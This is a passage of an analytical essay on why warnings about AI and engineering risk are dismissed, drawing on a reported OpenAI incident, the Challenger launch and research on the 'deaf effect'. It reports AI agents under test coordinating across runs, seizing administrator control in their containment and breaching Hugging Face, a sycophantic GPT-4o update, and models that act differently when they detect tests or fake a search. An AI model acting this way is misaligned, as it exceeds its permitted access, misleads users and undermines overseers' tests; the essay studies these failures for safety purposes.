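Nobody at OpenAI saw these events together at the time, so the attack would have looked less inevitable than it does in this list of dates. The team in May and the responders in June each saw one odd episode among a very large number of training and test runs. OpenAI later searched millions of runs to study the behaviour, but by then it knew what to look for.

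Agents had also gotten out of bounds before. Booth's source said that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company and that staff always tried to patch them. So the on-call staff on 27 June may well have thought this was one more thing to patch. They probably also underestimated what the models could do. Brockman has since said that the company misjudged this, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If the agents had been as weak as OpenAI believed, letting the test continue would have been reasonable.

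Other developers missed similar behaviour. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they traced cases to a contractor's mistake in setting up the tests. A company can evidently miss what its models are doing even when no executive has dismissed an emailed warning, which weakens the case that the dismissed emails caused what happened at OpenAI.

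The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight is much weaker for the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that models under test had taken administrator control of a service inside the environment that was supposed to contain them. It had reason to suspect that models which had found one flaw would find another. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed within two days.

The emails hold up fairly well too, because they named the weakness that later mattered. Nobody outside the company can tell how many other warnings the same executives received that spring about weaknesses that never mattered. An executive who had delayed a release for every one of them might not have released anything. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but it is referring to alarms and sightings in the technical record, not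 to the emails.

### Would better wording have helped?

The warnings failed in different ways, and better wording could have helped with some of them more than with others.

The internal team's observations in May never reached the leaders responsible for incidents. The team may have told nobody, perhaps because it didn't know whom to tell. OpenAI admits that this sort of agent behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into its usual categories of safety and security incident. If the team did file a report, the wording could have mattered a lot. A ticket that read "agents writing unexpected files to package store" would be accurate but sound like a housekeeping problem. A manager with no technical background could see that someone senior ought to know if the ticket instead described models under test passing messages between separate runs and reaching the internet, which the test environment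 exists to prevent.

The June alarm was different because the people who handled it understood much of what they had found. They settled the matter themselves, at the level where staff make routine decisions such as whether to restart a server. A rule that certain discoveries always go to a named leader would have brought the alarm to that leader, even if the on-call staff had worded the message badly.

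Better wording probably had its best chance of changing the outcome between 5 and 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents were already paying attention, and the tests were already down, so waiting a few more days would have caused relatively little disruption. If their summary had begun by saying that agents had been coordinating for weeks and that this was the second alarm in nine days, they might have asked whether the models should go back into the same environment at all. If it had begun with a vulnerability in a software store, they would have been more likely to ask only whether someone had fixed it. This is a guess, since only OpenAI has seen the messages.

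The emails reached executives, who understood them well enough to give a reason for refusing, which was the release date. A more vivid description of the danger would probably have achieved little, because the executives' reported answer didn't dispute the danger. A smaller request might have done better. A request such as "We need to monitor these tests properly" sounds like a delay of unknown length. If the employees had instead asked for, say, two engineers to spend two weeks extending the monitor OpenAI already used on its coding agents, with no change to the release date, the executives would have needed a different reason to refuse. Outsiders don't know whether the employees proposed something like this.

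Outside security researchers also had trouble getting through to OpenAI, and their experience suggests that the channel used to report a problem can matter more than the wording of the report. In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. They reported it through OpenAI's official reward programme for such flaws, but the report stalled. According to 凤凰网, it reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company directly, and they responded promptly.

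Even a warning backed by a demonstration may be poorly received. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI at first questioned the firm's methods. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. An employee worried about monitoring has no comparable demonstration to offer, because the concern is that nobody would notice an attack.

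### What OpenAI stopped, and what it changed

The schedule slipped anyway. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that by late August the company had paused some other model work and delayed the release of Astra. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

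Booth points out that OpenAI made the attack public though no law required it to. New state laws in California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

In response to this incident, OpenAI now requires staff to pause a run unless they can quickly show that an alarm is false. It is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including agents coordinating across runs without authorisation. Its new procedure is meant to settle in advance who can pause a test and who can approve restarting it. Under rules like these, the on-call staff on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test, because their investigation had shown that the alarm was real. The restart on 7 July would have needed a named person's approval, though that person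 could still have given it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, had it been running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been much better than finding out a week afterwards. But OpenAI got an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and its staff looked into it and let the test continue. An earlier alarm is only useful if the person who receives it has to act on it, so the rule about pausing may prove more useful than the monitoring.

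OpenAI changed its staffing as well as its rules. In August, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. That is a large shift to make in a month, and it came after employees had spent years asking for more attention to security.

The new safeguards have not fully worked. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past them and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that had gone unnoticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

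In the spring, OpenAI put a release date ahead of a safety concern, but in September a safety concern stopped a release. Nothing suggests that the researchers in September wrote better warnings, but they could point to the Hugging Face attack, and state investigators and members of Congress were asking executives what they had known. Employees still have some reason to be careful about speaking up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, around the same time, OpenAI fired three people who say it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they had mishandled sensitive information.

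## Why is a warning hard to prove before anything has gone wrong?

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring months before an attack, so they had no incident to point to. Engineers who warn about something that hasn't happened usually have incomplete evidence. How a company responds to that evidence depends largely on whether the people who want to ship must show that the system is safe enough, or the people who object must show that it isn't.

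Suppose the company behind the medicines assistant will tolerate one wrong dose per 1,000 long conversations. The team tests 500 long conversations and finds no wrong doses. But if the true rate were 6 per 1,000, the team would still find none about one time in twenty. So the team can't rule out a rate six times the limit, and the worried engineer can't show that the assistant exceeds the limit. With the same test results, the company would wait if the sponsors had to prove the assistant was safe, and ship if the engineer had to prove it was dangerous.

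Requiring proof of safety and requiring proof of danger both fail when a company takes them to the extreme. Nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, so a company that insisted on such proof would release nothing. If it insists on proof of danger instead, it may not get that proof until someone is hurt.

### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA normally put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. Before each space shuttle launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the burden seems to have moved to the people who wanted to wait. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed that evening's events from testimony.

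Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two booster rockets. It built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup. If both failed, hot gas could burn through the side of the rocket. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any flight.

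On that earlier flight, in January 1985, hot gas had got past the main O-ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it "black just like coal". The engineers thought cold rubber was too stiff to seal quickly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. But a smaller amount of gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and an O-ring had worked in two laboratory tests at 30°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how cold affects the rings.

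NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the shuttle might not fly until April with a limit of 53°F.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of launching.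 Thiokol rejoined the call, said the data were inconclusive and recommended launch. NASA's shuttle manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The launch director and NASA's top shuttle officials never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that this time it had tried to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly remembered it the same way, but others on the call didn't. One Thiokol engineer thought it was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please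 a major customer. Both explanations could be true, since a contractor that wants to please its customer is more likely to accept the customer's idea of what needs proving.

Lund was looking for a proof that did not exist. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on that morning, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. If the cold had raised the chance of disaster to, say, 1 in 8, the engineers would have been right to object, even though seven in eight such launches would have gone well.

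Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, tried a different argument while his colleagues were off the line. As he understood it, Thiokol had qualified the motor for 40°F to 90°F, and the forecast was colder than that. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because such a huge mass of fuel barely cools even in extreme cold.

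He lost the argument, but it was probably the best one anyone made that night, because he only had to show that nobody had established that the motor was fit for such cold. He didn't have to predict what the O-rings would do. In the same way, an engineer on the medicines assistant could easily prove that nobody has tested it on long conversations, even if it is impossible to prove before release that it will give wrong doses in them.

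### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Engineers and managers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was in any weather. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

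Counting successful flights couldn't show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. So the 24 successes favored the managers' figure only slightly.

Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets offered better evidence. A NASA safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 of them and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a mature design and careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought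 to be.

The near misses were also evidence, since hot gas had worn away parts of the O-rings on several flights, which the designers had never intended. On one flight, it ate a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Officials took each flight that survived such damage as a reason to accept the damage on the next one, a habit now called normalisation of deviance.

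Engineers disagreed about how often the shuttle's main engines would fail. Those at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300. An executive who asks engineers for a number may get several and can easily pick the most convenient one.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blames the way Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*. He counted 13 charts prepared for the decision, none of which plotted O-ring damage against temperature. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights and left out the flights without damage, which are needed to judge whether cold made a difference. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012), Tufte also complained that the charts listed the flights by launch date, which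 made any effect of temperature very hard to see.

Tufte drew the missing chart, plotting each flight's damage score against temperature. According to *Evidence is beautiful if it's artfully displayed* (2002), all four flights launched below 66°F had damage, and the forecast for Challenger was far colder than any of them. Tufte argues that with the right chart or table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

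Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn this chart because they didn't have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them in September 1985, along with much other data, and received none of it. The engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Tufte filled in the rest with air temperatures, which can be quite different from O-ring temperatures. The January 1985 flight took off in air at 64°F, but after days of cold weather its O-rings were at 53°F.

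Robison and colleagues also think Tufte measured the wrong thing. His damage score adds up several kinds of harm to the rings, but the engineers were afraid the rings would not seal at all. Leaking gas had left a short, light grey patch on the 75°F flight and a much longer, black one on the 53°F flight. The engineers took this to mean that the main ring was unreliable in ordinary weather and worse in the cold.

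The engineers argued that the design had a flaw, that nobody knew the full cause of the leaks, and that this launch was far outside their experience. They did not claim to have proved that cold caused the leaks. They would have preferred to stop all flights until someone found the cause. But NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign, so they felt they could argue only about temperature.

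Boisjoly was defending his own reputation, but the missing temperatures are a good answer to the charge that the engineers were incompetent. They're a weaker answer to Tufte's other claim, that clearer evidence would have persuaded people. Robison and colleagues accept that the presentation had flaws. During the call, NASA officials kept returning to the leak at 75°F. They said afterwards that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

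The engineers had one striking result that could have fit on a single page. In early 1985, Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as happens in the joint at launch. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. To present the evidence fairly, the engineers would also have had to include four motors that Thiokol fired on the ground with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F, all of which sealed. The page might have convinced NASA that cold made the seals worse, but it could not have proved that they would fail the next morning, which is what Lund thought he had to prove.

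### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

In April 2025 OpenAI had far more data than Thiokol ever had, but still made what it later called the wrong decision about an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a model update. It ran automated tests of skills, behaviour and safety, and gave a small number of users the new version to see whether they liked it (an A/B test). Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

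OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", which meant the testers had to make the case for waiting. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

Several changes had looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

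OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the release. If so, the testers had correctly identified the problem, but the company released the model anyway. Four employees said that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version, a measure the company watched closely.

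The trial result outweighed the worry partly because it was a number. A manager can compare a rise in daily users with the cost of a delay, but can't subtract "felt off" from that rise, so in practice the worry tends to count as zero. A manager who holds back a popular update also gives up a benefit that everyone in the meeting has seen, while one who releases it has to explain the decision only if something goes wrong.

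A worse problem with the trial was that a flattering model would be expected to do well in it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the testers are right. If a flattering model would win the trial nine times in ten and a sound model eight times in ten, a win should raise the manager's estimate to about 33%. The good result probably felt like a strong answer to the testers, but it was nearly worthless as one.

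Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests and trials over the vibe checks. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and as with the emails about monitoring, outsiders don't know how many similar worries proved unfounded. A company could learn how reliable such hunches are by writing down each tester's misgivings before a release and checking them a few months later.

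Sycophancy could also be measured. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on its own. The testers had no number to support their worry because OpenAI's test wasn't ready, and the company didn't wait for it.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. Other planned changes included letting volunteers try updates early and publishing each update's known limitations.

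OpenAI's promise to block releases on testers' judgement matters most, because it moves some of the burden of proof back to the people who want to release. But OpenAI didn't say how strong a tester's objection has to be, so a manager under pressure could still dismiss one as too weak. The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place, since the restored version was one of those that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI again favoured a measured benefit, keeping that version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

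### Failures that tests miss

Some AI failures are too rare to show up in any test of practical size but happen often once a product is popular. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would probably miss it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if each had only one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 80 times a week. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. An engineer who suspects such a flaw will almost always have to argue that it exists when the tests have found nothing.

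Tests can also differ from real use in ways that models notice. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of a model at work and asked it whether each was a test or a real conversation. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from each standard test set as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. Models sometimes behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, so they may behave worse in real use than good test results suggest. This is awkward for an engineer to explain to executives because it casts doubt on the tests behind the engineer's other warnings.

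The researchers' remedy is to take real conversations that users had with an older model, delete the last reply and have the new model write it instead. They then count how often the new model misbehaves and use this as a forecast. For kinds of misbehaviour that became much more or less frequent, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 comparisons, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. They were less good at estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4 they did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. In one form of deception, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for this was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

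Agents are harder to test because what they do depends on live systems. Testing an agent without those systems may miss the failure, but connecting it to them may cause the harm the test was meant to predict. OpenAI's own hacking tests, for example, led to the attack on Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the live systems. Given enough background information, that model produced records that another model could hardly tell from real ones.

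The safety officer who worked out the failure rate of rockets had nearly 2,900 flights to count. AI companies have no comparable record of severe failures, and they change their models every few months, so much of what they learn about one model may not apply to the next. Forecasts like these could slowly build a record, because anyone can compare them with what happened after release. An engineer whose earlier forecasts were roughly right would have a stronger case the next time. But all the models in this study belonged to the same series, and Williams and colleagues caution against relying on the method when a new model can do things earlier ones couldn't.

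## Why do executives set aside warnings they have heard?

An executive who sets aside an engineer's warning will usually be right, even if the company's engineers are good at spotting danger. Serious flaws are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose a company's AI products have 10,000 oddities that might worry an engineer, and 1% of these are serious. The engineers flag 90% of the serious ones, but also 10% of the harmless ones. Executives hear about 90 serious problems and 990 harmless ones, so only about one warning in twelve is about something serious.

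If one warning in twelve is correct, an executive who dismisses every warning will be right eleven times out of twelve, but this is still a bad policy if the remaining failure is expensive enough. If each delay costs $500,000 and always gives engineers time to fix the problem, twelve delays cost $6 million and prevent one serious failure on average. Delaying is therefore worthwhile whenever a failure would cost more than $6 million, or twelve times the cost of one delay. Wrong doses from a medicines assistant would probably cost more than that, but occasional wrong shoe sizes from a shopping assistant would not.

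The executive can also ask for a second opinion, which usually costs far less than a delay. Suppose a second engineer checks the 1,080 flagged issues, and she is just as accurate as the first but makes her mistakes independently. She will flag 81 of the serious ones and 99 of the harmless ones. An issue that both engineers flag therefore has a 45% chance of being serious, so a delay is worthwhile if a failure would cost at least a little over twice as much as the delay. Engineers on the same team tend to share blind spots, so in practice a second opinion would be less informative than this. Asking for one would still often be the best response to a warning that is probably wrong but might be very expensive to ignore.

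These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for AI companies. Many engineers keep quiet or play down bad news, so the concerns that reach an executive may be serious more often than one time in twelve. But the few people who complain directly to executives could be the ones who complain about everything.

Executives also learn less from experience than they might expect. Suppose an executive dismisses 48 warnings, four of which are about serious flaws, and only one of those four flaws causes visible harm within a year. The executive will see one failure that year and 47 apparent false alarms. Three of those 47 warnings were about serious flaws, but the executive may have changed jobs by the time those flaws cause trouble.

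### The same warning from a different messenger

People respond differently to the same warning depending on who delivers it, so reasonable doubt can't explain every dismissal. Software project researchers call it the "deaf effect" when a manager hears that a project is in serious trouble and carries on regardless.

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a role-playing experiment in which participants who considered the bad news relevant were willing to change course. Whether they considered it relevant depended on how credible the messenger seemed and on the messenger's gender. In an experiment described in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007), 105 undergraduates each played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to choose between launching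 the system and holding it for more testing. The messenger's credibility mattered in this experiment too, as did whether it was the messenger's job to report problems.

*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that people tended to ignore bad news from someone whose job didn't include reporting it. Many engineers who notice a safety problem are in this position. For example, an engineer who discovers that forty agents share one key may well work on the agents' features and not be responsible for auditing their security. Executives might take the same warning more seriously if it came from the security team, even if that team understands the agents less well.

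Executives can reasonably give weight to credibility. If the engineers in the example above wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless issues, instead of 10%, about 31% of their warnings would be serious. An executive who knows which colleagues rarely raise false alarms should listen to them more. It's harder to defend a response that depends on the messenger's gender or on whether the manager likes them.

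In *Collaborative partner or opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that managers are more likely to heed a warning from someone they see as a partner than from someone they see as an opponent. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* repeated the test with students at two Belgian universities. Each student played a senior vice-president at an insurance company who is about to launch a pension system. The system should earn the company €60 million if it is the first of its kind and works reliably. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, reports serious weaknesses in the testing and advises against going ahead as planned. Some students read that Johnson had long helped project teams succeed, while others read that he had long worked against them and embarrassed their managers.

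The students who saw Johnson as a partner were much less inclined to press on (standardised coefficient −0.44, where 0 means no link and −1 is about as strong as a link can get). Some students also read that most of their peers change course after such a warning. This had a weaker effect (−0.15), and only when Johnson was a partner. The analysis covers 103 of the 171 students, partly because 44 couldn't correctly recall whether Johnson had mentioned their peers.

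The unfriendly version told students in capital letters that Johnson was "not to be trusted", which is a fair reason to discount someone's report. His findings were the same in every version, so the effect looks like bias, but it may partly reflect that instruction. The students who pressed on weren't necessarily wrong either. The company would gain nothing from a system that was unreliable or late. If changing course meant launching too late, the company would certainly lose the €60 million, whereas pressing on left a chance of earning it. But Johnson also warned that an unreliable system could have severe consequences for the company. The experiment is good evidence that a manager's relationship with the messenger affects the decision, but it doesn't show which students decided badly.

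Support from top management may not solve this for engineers. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* presented the same auditor to 93 accounting students and found that top management's support made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help when students saw Johnson as an opponent, and it may have backfired when they saw him as a partner.

Some warnings also threaten the person who hears them. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment with 83 experienced members of company audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. The members judged how credible an allegation that executives had misreported the company's finances was, and decided how much to spend investigating it. They gave less weight to anonymous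 allegations, particularly those that threatened a director's own reputation. An executive who approved the forty agents and told the board they were secure has a similar reason to hope the engineer is mistaken.

### Power and confidence

Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that managers are also more likely to ignore bad news when they overestimate their control over events. People with power may be especially prone to this sort of confidence. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See and colleagues (2011) argue that power makes people surer of their own judgement and so less willing to take advice.

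Their evidence from real workplaces is weak. They asked 208 people about to start a business degree to rate their own power at work, and asked about four colleagues of each person how open that person was to advice. Colleagues rated people who reported more power as slightly less open to advice, but the correlation was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. The link became statistically significant, at −0.12, only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together and whether they thought the person was a good leader.

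A laboratory task gave a clearer result. Sixty-three students estimated the tuition fees at seven American universities, then could revise their estimates after seeing what they thought were another student's answers. These were actually the correct fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, students moved 45% of the way towards them. Students who generally felt powerful moved less (a coefficient of −0.32), apparently because they were more confident in their first guesses. In two further experiments, See and colleagues made some participants feel more powerful, and those participants also took less advice. In one of the two, their final answers were less accurate.

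Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported much larger effects. They had 107 students guess strangers' weights from photographs. Students who had just written a few sentences about having power over someone completely ignored another person's estimate on 65.6% of their guesses, compared with 34.2% for students who had written about a trip to the supermarket. In a second experiment, students guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. When the adviser had practised the task, students who had written about having power ignored the advice 75.5% of the time, compared with 9.4% for students who had written about being under someone else's power. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people treat an expert's advice as a challenge and start competing with the expert.

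These numbers deserve little weight, even though they would explain a lot about how some executives treat engineers. Harvard concluded after an 18-month investigation that Francesca Gino had committed academic misconduct in other papers, according to The Harvard Crimson, and revoked her tenure in May 2025. She maintains her innocence, Poets&Quants (2025) reported. Even without that history, it would be surprising if a few sentences about power nearly doubled the rate at which people ignore advice, because differences in power at work hardly mattered in the survey by See and colleagues.

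None of these participants ran a company. Chief executives have far more power than a 28-year-old about to start business school, and many reached that position by making bets that more cautious colleagues opposed. The effect may therefore be stronger in executives, but that's a guess.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

A manager can come to treat a danger signal as routine even if he or she is modest and both likes and trusts the engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

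Engineers first found that hot gas had worn away part of an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They investigated and found a reason to think the damage was tolerable, such as the supposed safety factor of three. Managers reviewed the analysis, recorded the risk as acceptable and let the shuttle fly. Its safe return made the analysis look correct.

The next time engineers found damage, they compared it with the damage NASA had already accepted. The original design allowed no damage, but by then that standard seemed out of date. If the new damage was slightly worse, the engineers had to justify only the difference. After several rounds of this, NASA was accepting damage that would probably have shocked the same people at the start, although nobody had decided to take a large risk.

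A reckless manager knows that the danger is serious and goes ahead anyway, perhaps hiding the evidence. The people Vaughan studied mostly followed the rules, held the required reviews and wrote down what they found. They believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly. The threat of punishment may restrain a reckless manager, but it does little to restrain people who don't think they are taking a serious risk. A company can also come to treat a danger as normal over a series of well-documented meetings, so a lack of secrecy doesn't prove that its decisions are safe.

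Both problems can occur in the same organisation. Thiokol's managers overruled a new objection from their engineers the night before the launch, which is hard to describe as a slow drift. The OpenAI executives who reportedly answered an email about weak monitoring by pointing to the release schedule weren't calling the danger normal either. Normalisation seems a better description of what happened lower down at OpenAI, where staff were used to patching holes after agents got out of bounds and let a test continue after the June alarm.

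A run of harmless incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of doing serious damage each time it escapes its test environment. The chance that ten escapes in a row do no serious damage is about 60%. After ten such escapes, the staff would know the problem well and be good at cleaning up after it, but they would have learned little about how dangerous the eleventh might be.

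### Deadlines, bonuses and the stock market

In practice, somebody usually gains by ignoring a warning, though none of the explanations so far depends on that. *The recent debacles at Boeing and Meta highlight the dangers* (MacLellan, 2024) reports that workers at Spirit AeroSystems, which makes fuselages for Boeing, have claimed that managers shrugged off their warnings about quality because of pressure to meet production schedules. It also describes Meta employees who recommended strong protections for children whose parents run Instagram accounts for them. Meta instead introduced an automated safety system, which failed to stop inappropriate contact. Meta replied that it keeps accounts showing potentially suspicious behaviour away from its money-making tools, and planned to restrict such accounts further.

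Pay can lead a sensible executive to oppose a delay that would benefit the company. Suppose the earlier warning, which had a one-in-twelve chance of being serious, concerns a failure that would cost the company $20 million. Ignoring it would cost the company about $1.7 million on average, so the company should accept the $500,000 delay. But suppose the executive in charge would lose a $100,000 bonus if the launch slipped. If the product failed, there would be an even chance of the executive being blamed and losing $1 million in pay and shares. Shipping would therefore cost the executive about $42,000 on average, which is less than the lost bonus. The executive needn't be consciously greedy to choose shipping, because it is easy to find an engineer's evidence unconvincing when believing it would cost you $100,000.

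The sums at the largest AI companies are much bigger. Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI for one at more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Investors who buy at such prices are paying for future growth, so delaying a model can cost shareholders, including employees who own shares, far more than the revenue lost during the delay. A listing also gives executives some reason to be careful, because both companies will have to disclose their risks to investors in writing.

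### Would a less careful company take the lead?

Executives at AI companies also justify pressing on by arguing that if they delay, a less careful company will take the lead and put everyone in more danger. An insurance company launching a pension system could hardly make that argument.

Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his colleagues knew how dangerous the technology was but were racing to build it first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, some senior people go ahead despite believing the warnings,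 which neither false alarms nor the deaf effect would explain.

The argument that a safety fix could let a careless rival win the race can be correct, depending on the numbers. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of being the first to build a very powerful system. If it gets there first, the chance of a catastrophe is 6% without a safety fix and 4% with it. If a careless rival gets there first, the chance is 10%. Skipping the fix therefore gives an overall risk of 6.8%. Making the fix is safer as long as the delay doesn't reduce the company's chance of being first from 80% to below about 53%. If the fix only reduced the risk from 6% to 5.8%, that threshold would be about 76%. On these assumptions, competition is a poor reason to skip a fix unless the fix is minor.

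The argument also depends on the rival being worse. If the risk is 6% whichever company wins, making the fix can only help, however long it takes. Staff at each company may sincerely believe theirs is the careful one, but they can't all be right. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said neither was acting responsibly.

Many warnings have little to do with the race to build the most capable model. Stopping an email assistant from forwarding customers' mailboxes to strangers might delay one product by a few weeks, but it wouldn't noticeably slow the research that decides who wins that race. An executive who responds to that warning by talking about rivals is defending a launch date with an argument about what would happen to the world if a rival won.

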